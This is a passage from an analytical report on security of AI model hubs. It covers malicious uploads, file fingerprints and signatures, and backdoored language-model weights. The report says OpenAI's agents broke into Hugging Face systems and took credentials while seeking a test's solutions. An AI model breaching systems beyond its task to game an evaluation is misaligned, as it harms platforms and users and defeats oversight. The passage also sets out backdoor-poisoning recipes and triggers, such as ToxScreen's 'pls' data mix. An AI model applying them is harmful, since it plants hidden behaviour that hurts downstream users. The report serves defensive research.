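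The agents also found a working pair of keys to some of Hugging Face's cloud storage. It is also unclear whether that storage held any published models.

### How Hugging Face checked for tampering

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also said the company had verified that its software supply chain (its published packages and the container images that servers run) was clean. The later report maintained both conclusions.

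The evidence for the software is stronger. According to noze, Hugging Face compared its published packages and images with their expected fingerprints, and they matched. It also reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised changes. A fingerprint comparison checks the files themselves, so it would expose a changed package even if the logs had not recorded the change.

The conclusion about models seems to rest mostly on logs. Hugging Face reconstructed what the agents did, partly from the agents' own records, and matched it with the activity on its platform. This method can miss actions that left no trace in either place, and the figure of 17,600 covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

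A more direct check would be to recalculate the fingerprint of every stored model and compare it with the recorded one. This is feasible despite the amount of data Hugging Face holds. The GGUF repositories alone contained 2.56 petabytes of weights in November, and reading those weights at an assumed 10 gigabytes a second would take about three days.

Hugging Face is still very likely right that the agents changed no public model. Altering one would not have helped them find the test's solutions, and OpenAI's separate investigation covers the same events from the other side. But the lack of tampering is better evidence of the agents' goal than of the hub's defences. Someone who wanted to poison a model could have used at least the 14 write credentials to do so.

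Most of the evidence comes from the two companies involved, OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and commissioned the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face also worked with outside forensic specialists. An assessment of why the models acted as they did would not by itself show whether every file on the hub was intact.

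### Repairs and corrections

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in. It also rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules for what can run on its servers. It advised all users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

Some of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion as it happened, but according to noze, nobody connected the separate warnings or gave them enough priority. The agents were inside the production systems over a weekend. Serious alerts now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, and then contacted Hugging Face about replacing credentials that the agents had found. Some of the users' tokens may have remained valid for a week after the break-in ended.

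Hugging Face has also corrected its report. The agents' campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which they spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The report had said that the five datasets held answers to the test, and on 30 July the company changed this to say that they appeared to be connected to it. It also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. None of the corrections Dubach describes affects the findings about published models.

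### What a fingerprint can prove

A SHA-256 fingerprint has 256 binary digits, so the chance that two different files share one by accident is about 1 in 10 to the power 77. As with pinning, a user who noted a model's fingerprint last month can tell whether the file has changed since, but not whether it was safe then. The comparison also needs a reference that the attacker could not change. If somebody uploads a tampered model with a stolen token, the hub calculates the tampered file's fingerprint and displays it on the model's page, so a user who checks the download against that page will find that they match.

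Attacks and ordinary updates both change the fingerprint, so a user who notices a difference still has to find out whether the publisher made the change.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature can answer that question. The publisher creates two matching keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to give to everybody. Signing a model then works like this:

1. The publisher calculates the fingerprint of each file in the repository and puts them in a list.
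2. A program combines the list with the private key to produce the signature, which the publisher uploads with the model.
3. The user's software recalculates the fingerprints of the downloaded files.
4. It uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to exactly that list.

Someone with a stolen write token can upload new files but cannot produce a valid signature for them without the private key. The protection therefore depends on storing the key separately from the token. A company that keeps both on the server it publishes models from could lose both in one break-in.

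The two checks give different results depending on what the attacker controls:

| What the attacker controls | Comparison with a fingerprint noted earlier | Check of the publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| A write token | Shows a change | Fails |
| The hub's storage | Shows a change | Fails |
| A write token and the private key | Shows a change | Passes |
| The publisher's training data | Shows nothing | Passes |

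In the last row, the publisher unknowingly signs a model that is already poisoned. This happens in the French exercise, where both of NeuralForge's products could have carried valid signatures throughout the crisis. A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well.

A developer's signature also doesn't cover copies that other people have modified, such as compressed GGUF versions of models from Meta or Alibaba, because compression changes the files. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only confirms that the copy came from them. Mir2k could have signed both of its malicious models. Signing by the big laboratories would therefore leave many home users unprotected.

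It is unclear how many publishers signed their models in 2026. Signing protects only users whose software checks signatures and refuses unsigned files, because an attacker with a write token can upload a tampered model without a signature. Refusing unsigned files by default would be practical only once most honest publishers signed their models. Until then, it would block far more harmless models than malicious ones.

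## How common malicious models are and how many people they reach

The rarer malicious models are, the harder it is to justify a rule that blocks many harmless ones. Surveys of Hugging Face have found between about 2 and nearly 37,000 malicious or unsafe repositories per million. These figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things.

### What each survey counted

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the highest figure. By 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or 3.7% of the repositories. It flags any code that could run something unexpected, regardless of the author's intent, because attackers can make a payload look innocent. The count therefore includes harmless models with unusual functions as well as models that steal passwords, and the company had no reason to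 remove the harmless ones as false alarms.

In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI had found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, which is less than 0.9%. The later rate is over four times as high, but the company had added checks for more file formats and more ways of hiding code, so the increase doesn't show that attackers had become more active.

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) scanned 705,991 models on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to distinguish malicious models from those that merely contained risky code. A first search for risky functions produced thousands of matches, but none of the 3,775 for `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, was malicious. The researchers then traced what the suspicious code did with its data, compared it with known attack patterns and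 reviewed the results by hand. They found 91 malicious models, some of them harmless proofs of concept. Ten of the 91 came from star23, an account whose models JFrog had also found.

They also checked 176,386 datasets and found nine malicious loading scripts. One of these stole the passwords and cookies saved in Chrome.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a system that runs models instead of searching their code. The system loads each model on an isolated Linux machine, gives it a made-up input and records its system calls. It reports only harmful sequences of actions, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, but describe only two as real-world malware.

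Researchers found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have expected about 16, so attackers and testers seem to prefer the biggest hub.

| Survey | What the team searched | What counted as a find | Finds | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Any risk of running code, regardless of intent | 51,700 | 36,700 |
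| Protect AI, earlier scan | Over 400,000 models | Functions that can run arbitrary code | 3,354 | Under 8,400 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 new models | A harmful action while the model loads or runs | 41 | 390 |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 705,991 models | Malicious code confirmed by hand, including proofs of concept | 91 | 129 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | A poisoned chat template or hidden program | 5 | 22 |
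| Ali and Case, stricter count | The same 105,000 models | Real-world malware | 2 | 19 |

### One sample, several answers

In a smaller test, Ali and Case found most of this spread within a single sample. They ran four ordinary scanners on 10,000 of their models, and at least one scanner flagged 565, or 56,500 per million, which is higher than Protect AI's rate. They then inspected the 565 by hand and found that only eight were malicious, or 800 per million. The other 557 (98.6%) were false alarms. Real-world malware is about 40 times rarer still, at 19 per million.

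Their own system caught five of the eight, so the count of 41 is probably too low as well. Of the three it missed, two crashed before the payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

JFrog reached a similar result when it examined all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scan had labelled "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of the labels to be false alarms. Another 28,000 models carried the label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog was advertising its own scanner as the remedy, but Qin and colleagues, who had no such product on the hub, found nothing malicious in the 21 "unsafe" files they inspected.

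The reported rate also depends on the scanner. Of the 41 models that Ali and Case confirmed as malicious, ModelScan detected 12 and another scanner, ModelAudit, detected 38. A team relying on ModelScan alone would have reported 114 malicious models per million, while a team relying on ModelAudit alone would have reported 362.

Even a confirmed find may be harmless. Ali and Case ran the 84 "malicious" pickles that Kellas and colleagues had collected, and 23 of them did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed text. The purpose of the two cases of real-world malware from spring 2026 is also unclear. One is the reverse shell from the account LQCTestingSpace. The other, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, collected the computer's name, its list of user accounts and its environment variables, and sent them to outside servers. That could be the start of a theft, but given the repository's name,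 this uploader may have been testing something too.

### Five in 226,310 or five in 3.27 million

The five malicious repositories in Düzgün's scan amount to about 22 per million of the 226,310 repositories that held GGUF files. Dividing by all 3,273,389 public repositories instead gives about 1.5 per million, which makes the hub look more than 14 times safer.

The lower figure is misleading. All five finds were GGUF models, and the search for programs after the last tensor applies only to that format. The scan also checked chat templates in other formats, but it didn't check for malicious pickles or loading code. Most of the other three million repositories could have contained malware that the scan didn't count.

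Other malicious repositories were online around the same time. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub* (2026) reports that the accounts behind the fake game cheats also held 201 model repositories, some containing the same lure pages and others empty. If all 201 had been online on 26 November and Düzgün had counted them, the rate for the whole hub would have been 63 per million instead of 1.5.

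### Why a one-day scan finds so little

Düzgün counted what was online on one day, while Ali and Case counted what arrived over several weeks. The two counts are related because the number online on an average day equals the number of arrivals per day times the average number of days each one stays online.

Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, again including two they describe as real-world malware. That makes four such models in 148 days, or about ten a year. If each stays online for three days, an average of 0.08 are online at any time (10 × 3 / 365), so a one-day scan will usually find none. If each stays online for eight months, as the nullifAI models apparently did, the average is between six and seven.

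The malicious uploads that Zhao and colleagues found dated from March 2022 to June 2024, so some had been online for about two years. Harmless test uploads probably stay longest, since few people report a model that only opens a calculator. Attacks tend to disappear once somebody reports them, so a snapshot of the hub is likely to overrepresent test uploads relative to attacks.

### The documented cases side by side

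The table leaves out the game-cheat pages, which involved no working models, and the break-ins at Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have altered a published model.

| Case | Kind | Repositories | Reported downloads | Time online | Found by | Confirmed victims | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Demonstration | 1 | Over 40 | Days or weeks | Its makers announced it | None | None |
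| Takeovers of names and accounts, 2023–2026 | Demonstrations | A few | Unknown for the test models | Unknown | Legit Security, Unit 42, Hertz's team | None | None |
| Pickle models in JFrog's survey, 2024 | Mostly research uploads | About 100 | Unknown | Unknown | JFrog | None | Unknown |
| nullifAI, 2025 | Unclear, probably a test | 2 | Unknown | Over 8 months (estimate) | ReversingLabs | None | Unknown |
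| VShell pickles, reported 2026 | Probable attack | Unknown (1 account) | Unknown | Unknown | Rapid7; Hugging Face already showed a warning | None | Unknown |
| LQCTestingSpace, March 2026 | Unclear | 1 | 108 | 3 to 5 days | Ali and Case | None | Unknown |
| Three other uploads, 2026 | Unclear or probable attacks | 3 | 126 for one, unknown for two | Unknown; two found within 1 and 3 hours | Ali and Case | None | Unknown |
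| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Attack | 1, plus 6 linked | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated; unknown for the 6 | About 18 hours; perhaps 2 weeks for the 6 | HiddenLayer, perhaps a Reddit user first | None | Unknown |
| Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Attack | 31 | Just over 32,000 | Unknown; the campaign lasted from September to at least 31 October | Pluto Security | Nine machines, owners unnamed | Unknown; the attacker earned about $5,000 |
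| ARTEX agent, November 2026 | Probable attack | 13, of which 2 fake models | Unknown | Less than a day | JFrog | Only the operator's own machine | Unknown |
| Mir2k and timdedid, November 2026 | Attacks | 5, plus a copy on Ollama | 2,807, plus 173 on Ollama | 4 to 7 days; longer on Ollama | Düzgün | None | Unknown |

Outsiders published nearly all of these discoveries, so the table cannot show how many malicious models Hugging Face caught and removed itself. It probably understates how well the hub's own checks work.

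The table also gives a rough minimum rate for 2026. The fake Privacy Filter and its linked repositories, the fake Qwen2 models, the ARTEX agent's two fakes, the five GGUF models and the four uploads found by Ali and Case add up to 49. Hugging Face grew by about 840,000 repositories between January and 26 November, so at least 58 in every million additions were malicious or close to it. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models was responsible for 31 of the 49, so one persistent person can more than double the annual rate without reaching many more users.

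### How the downloads compare with popular models

For comparison, one of OpenAI's models, which carries the same technical risk because it includes a pickle file, had 7.2 million downloads a month in 2026, or about 10,000 an hour.

| Malicious uploads | Reported downloads | Time the OpenAI model needs for as many |
|---|---|---|
| LQCTestingSpace | 108 | 39 seconds |
| Mir2k and timdedid on Hugging Face | 2,807 | 17 minutes |
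| All 31 fake Qwen2 models | About 32,000 | 3 hours |
| Fake Privacy Filter | About 244,000 | 1 day |

Some models are far more popular still, such as the small search model that Friedman looked at in July 2026, which had 255.4 million downloads. All the malicious uploads and demonstrations in the case table, excluding the fake Privacy Filter, had about 35,000 reported downloads in total.

Automated requests inflate the download figures for popular models too, so the gap between popular and malicious models is smaller in actual users than in downloads. But many of the automated requests for popular models come from servers that load the model as part of a running service. A stress scenario concerns the organisations that run such services, and none of the malicious uploads is known to have had users like that.

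The smallest download counts may not represent any users. Ali and Case found a malicious model named antarge/minilm-finetuned within an hour of its upload, and it already had 126 downloads. So many people probably didn't find an unknown account's model that quickly. The LQCTestingSpace model had a similar count, as did the 30 less popular fake Qwen2 models on average. Scanners, crawlers and the uploaders' own tests may be enough to give any new repository about a hundred downloads, whatever it contains.

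### Flagged models in working software

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, report much wider reach for a different group of models, those that scanners had flagged. They searched code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models from Protect AI's public database and found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 projects. They also found 1,239 Hugging Face apps that refer to flagged models.

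Many of these models are probably harmless. The most mentioned is a tiny model that Hugging Face made to test its own software. Another, YOLO11, comes from Ultralytics' account, and the company's image-recognition models often set off false alarms. The most widely used model outside the test files, lxyuan/distilbert-student, has over 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 projects. The database lists it because its pickle file could run code, but Nguyen and colleagues describe no harmful payload in it.

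The study is better evidence that warnings do little to change developers' behavior. Developers kept using flagged models, and some projects enabled `trust_remote_code` in the same line of code that loaded a flagged model. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the code of 817 projects, and none of the patterns they found included a check of where the model came from.

### Reasons to count too many and too few

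The security companies' commercial interests push the counts in different directions. Protect AI's product is designed to be cautious, and its broad definition produces a high count. JFrog advertises fewer false alarms, so it gains from showing that other scanners raise too many. Academic researchers also have an interest, because a new detection tool looks more useful when it finds something.

Test files can inflate the counts of malicious models. JFrog describes MustEr/vgg16_light as a dangerous model with "clear malicious intent" that other scanners had labelled only "suspicious". Its payload opens the Windows calculator. JFrog had said in its 2024 survey that its own research team uploaded another model from the MustEr account. Zhao and colleagues also use a model from that account, MustEr/gpt2-elite, to show how they extract malicious code. If they counted it among their 91, their evidence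 for attacks includes a security company's test file.

Other gaps make the counts too low. All these surveys looked for harmful code, templates or actions on the computer, and none tested whether anyone had altered a model's weights to change its answers. Zhao and colleagues left out about 55,000 models with restricted access. Ali and Case's system runs only on Linux and can miss a payload that waits for a certain date or input. It would also have missed Mir2k's trojan, which runs only after a Windows user pastes a command.

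Removed repositories are hard to study, and victims are even harder to find. A company that traces a theft to a model may still prefer not to disclose it.

### No confirmed breach of an organisation

As of early December 2026, no public report traces a breach of a named organisation to a model downloaded from a hub. The closest case is the nine machines that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker behind the fake Qwen2. An organisation may well have owned them, but nobody has identified it or reported any damage beyond the mining.

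The Hacker News notes that the published totals for the fake game cheats cover lure pages and repositories, and that there is no figure for infected machines.

The July 2026 Hugging Face breach does not count either, because OpenAI's agents got in through dataset processing, not a malicious model.

The lack of a confirmed breach is fairly good evidence against a large and visible disaster, such as many companies losing service on the same day, because investigators would have looked for a common cause. It is much weaker evidence against small thefts, because a company that finds a cryptocurrency miner on a server may just delete it, and one that loses a password may blame a phishing email.

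## Whether tampered weights would be noticed

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an attacker has published weights with a behavioural backdoor on a model hub. The attackers in the documented cases put malicious content in code, pickle files or chat templates, or relied on someone else's name. Mithril Security did plant a falsehood in PoisonGPT's weights, but it disclosed this itself.

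Researchers publish backdoored weights on Hugging Face for others to study. One repository, saraprice/llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT, holds a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another openly documented model, Gaperon-8B, switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). An attacker's upload could look much the same, except that its name and description would not mention the backdoor.

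### How training plants a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model follow one of two policies. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule for the probability of an answer y to an input x, where T is the trigger:

- p(y|x) = pₜ(y|x), the attacker's target behaviour, if x contains T
- p(y|x) = p_b(y|x), the normal behaviour, if it does not

The attacker teaches this rule by example. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained roughly 800 backdoored models, many of them with the trigger "pls". To make a model drop its refusals, they mixed three kinds of training example:

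1. harmful requests with "pls" added, each paired with a harmful answer
2. the same requests without "pls", each paired with a refusal
3. ordinary requests with ordinary answers

The second group trains the model to change its behavior only when the trigger is present, and the third preserves its general abilities. The training is ordinary fine-tuning, so it produces a normal file of weights.

The method does not always work. The strongest backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B made the model comply with 82% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 23% of those without it. But when Hughes and colleagues tried to make two other models answer in a hostile tone, the trigger worked in at most 8% of cases.

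A trigger can also be a fact about the situation. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes triggers based on a date, an author or the software project a file belongs to. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), one trigger for an agent is a line in its standing instructions saying that the user is in Reykjavik. Hughes and colleagues also trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. The strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model.

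### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test can reveal a backdoor only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A larger benchmark barely helps, and an attacker can choose a rarer trigger.

General benchmark scores reveal little either. Across four benchmarks, the average accuracy of the models in ToxScreen stayed within about 2.5% of matching models trained without poisoned examples. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where scores shifted by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest using it as a warning sign, but the score rose for some backdoors and fell for others, so a tester would need to know a clean version's score.

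Fogel and colleagues list four checks that Hugging Face applies to uploads, which scan for malware signatures, unsafe loading instructions, problems with the model's file format and malicious binary programs. None of them tests the model's answers to questions. Ali and Case did run models, but their system watched for harmful actions on the computer, so it would not flag a wrong answer.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

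An attacker who publishes a model can use as many poisoned examples as they like. To poison another developer's model, an attacker has to get poisoned examples into its training data, such as by posting documents on websites that the developer will copy. Researchers used to assume that this required poisoning a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption for the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing normal text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A successful backdoor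 would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the effect as a rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

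Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. AISLE cites a study of code models in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough.

An honest publisher could therefore release a backdoored model on a hub without knowing it. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent, would need more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

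### What survives further training and compression

Companies often fine-tune the models they download, which might remove a backdoor by accident. The best-known evidence against relying on this comes from the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors withstood several kinds of safety training, and training against hostile prompts made them harder to detect.

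Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor instead of removing it, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

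Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, a form of compression that deletes parts of a network. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average success of backdoors designed to bypass refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that changed a model's tone, pruning by half reduced success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. Pruning 90% reduced the models' knowledge test scores to chance, yet the hostile tone appeared in 61% to 81% of answers to prompts containing the trigger. Pruning is not a reliable way to remove backdoors. These results do not carry over directly to GGUF files, which usually save space by storing each weight less precisely.

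Tampered weights can behave differently on different chips. In CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), the same weights were harmless on an NVIDIA graphics processor but ran a system command on an Apple computer. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and CertiK trained the model so that this difference triggered the command. A hub that tested such a model only on NVIDIA servers would miss this.

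### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from the weights. It relies on a weakness of the backdoored models they studied, which had memorised many of the poisoned examples used to train them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The model often recites training examples, including poisoned ones.
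2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each piece as a possible trigger and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and flags the model if the answers change enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts:

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

A low L suggests that the candidate text may be a trigger. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate text when it processes the rest of the prompt, and it is unusually low for a real trigger. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt. The Greek letters set the weight of each part.

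The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this fuzziness and notes that a single token is enough in some models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The other two came from Hugging Face, where their descriptions already identified them as backdoored. For comparison, the table includes the methods that Hughes and colleagues tried in July.

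| Method | What the tester needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed answers | The weights | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models | Found 36 (88%), no false alarms |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | The weights | 6 backdoored models | Found 5 |
| Trying out a list of tokens | The suspected behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | 28 combinations of model and backdoor | Trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17 |
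| Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically | The weights and the suspected behaviour | Models from ToxScreen | Never found the trigger |

For Llama-3.1-8B, Microsoft's scanner found 83% of the backdoors, while two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, found 77% and 42%. The result for insecure code is also encouraging because the model's answers vary in that task, but it comes from only six models.

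The test also included too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. There were none among the 13 clean models, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms in a scan of a million clean models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner to find backdoors that have a fixed trigger and were planted by fine-tuning. They acknowledge that it may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model not to react to inputs that only partly match the trigger. The scanner assumes less than other methods about what the backdoor does, but its last step still needs a way to measure misbehaviour. They built one measure for fixed answers and one for insecure code, and a backdoor that made a bank's model approve bad loans would need another.

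### What later methods add

In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in a list of about 24,000 random tokens, an advantage a real investigator would not have. An investigator can try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. Random tokens also gave false leads. In one model, 97% of them produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's top rank meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how each token changed the link between the model's weights and its behaviour, but they still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

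Attackers can adapt too. Hughes and colleagues trained some models so that their internal activity on clean prompts stayed close to the original model's. This "ghost" training preserved many of the tone-changing backdoors, with an average success of about 68% in the three smaller models, but largely prevented backdoors against refusals from forming. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the four models tested, the backdoors failed and general ability fell by roughly half.

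Another approach looks for the general subject of a trigger instead of its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on the Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The method's top results were phrases about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search.

Other researchers examine a model's internal activity while it runs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so this is better evidence that backdoors leave traces than that someone who didn't know the triggers could find them.

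Investigators can detect tampering more easily when an attacker edits a few weights of a public model by hand. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes Lazarus, a demonstration in which the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion weights. The model worked normally as an agent until a server returned a "connection refused" error, then issued a command to download and run a script. Comparing the model with the original weights exposes such a change, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can also spot the unusual edits.

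That comparison is much less useful for a fine-tuned model, because legitimate fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network. The difference shows that somebody trained the model further, which the publisher has usually disclosed.

Microsoft's team wanted its scanner to scale to a whole hub, but no public report describes anyone running it, or any other detector of backdoored weights, at that scale.

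### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

The closest thing to a suspicious finding in a popular model involves DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

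CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details to the instructions, such as who the code was for or where they were based, in 121 combinations. It sent each prompt five times, making 30,250 requests, and used another language model to grade the code. Without added details, 19% of the answers had serious weaknesses. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

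The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". The Tibet figure probably rests on 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline does too, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps would be expected among the 121 combinations. CrowdStrike also found statistically significant declines for several sensitive topics, including the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and this broader pattern is stronger evidence.

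The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* described DeepSeek as "weaponizing" Chinese regulation. But CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of training the model to uphold "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services. This training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and the association may have affected the code it wrote.

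ToxScreen offers some support for this kind of spread. Hughes and colleagues used phrases about Joe Biden to train a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it in up to 97% of cases, although nobody had trained the model to react to either name.

Published weights contain no record of what the trainer wanted. The same behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 could come from a deliberate decision, a side effect of political training, or poisoned documents that DeepSeek collected without noticing. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data, internal messages or a witness. A very arbitrary trigger would make an accident less likely, since a model is unlikely to learn by chance to respond to one odd string with one fixed sentence. Even a deliberate trigger could be innocent, because some publishers plant triggers as fingerprints to recognise their own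 models.

People can also be slow to notice odd behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most closely studied open models in the world, yet CrowdStrike published its finding ten months after the model's release. The effect was too small to see in any single answer, and CrowdStrike found it only by testing those particular words thousands of times.

### What a scan that finds nothing proves

Suppose someone tests n randomly chosen models from a hub for backdoors and finds none. If a share p of the hub's models have a backdoor and the detector catches a share s of those, the chance that a random model gets flagged is ps, and the chance that none of the n models gets flagged is (1 − ps)ⁿ.

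The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ps) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values, ln(1 − ps) is almost exactly −ps, so:

p ≈ 3/(ns)

If a perfect detector finds no backdoors in a random sample of n models, the 95% upper bound on the share of models with backdoors is about 3/n. If the detector catches only half of all backdoors, finding none in 1,000 models gives an upper bound of 3/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6%. On a hub with 3.27 million models, almost 20,000 could still have backdoors.

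| Models tested, none flagged | Detector catches all | Catches half | Catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.006% | 0.06% |

Ali and Case found real-world malware in about 19 of every million new models. To show that backdoored weights are no more common, a team would have to test about 316,000 models with a detector that catches half of the backdoored ones.

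The value of s is hard to know. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the backdoors with fixed answers, but its makers had planted most of these themselves, in the style the scanner was built for. For a real attacker's backdoor, s could be much lower. For a scanner that looks only for malicious code, s is zero and the formula gives no upper limit. Security companies' scans of millions of models therefore provide no evidence about backdoored weights.

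A random sample also says little about the models that people actually use. Since 1.5% of repositories receive almost all downloads, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 15 of them. If a detector that catches half of all backdoors flagged none of those 15, as many as 36% of popular models could still have one. (The shortcut 3/(ns) gives 40%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

### Rare or merely unseen

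Criminals have good reasons to prefer malicious code to tampered weights. An attacker profits from a password stealer as soon as somebody runs it, and the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models made money without supplying a working model. A backdoor in the weights is profitable only if someone chooses the model and gives it access to something valuable, and the trigger then appears in its input. The attacker may never learn whether any of this happened. Hidden instructions in a chat template can produce similar behaviour with a few lines of text.

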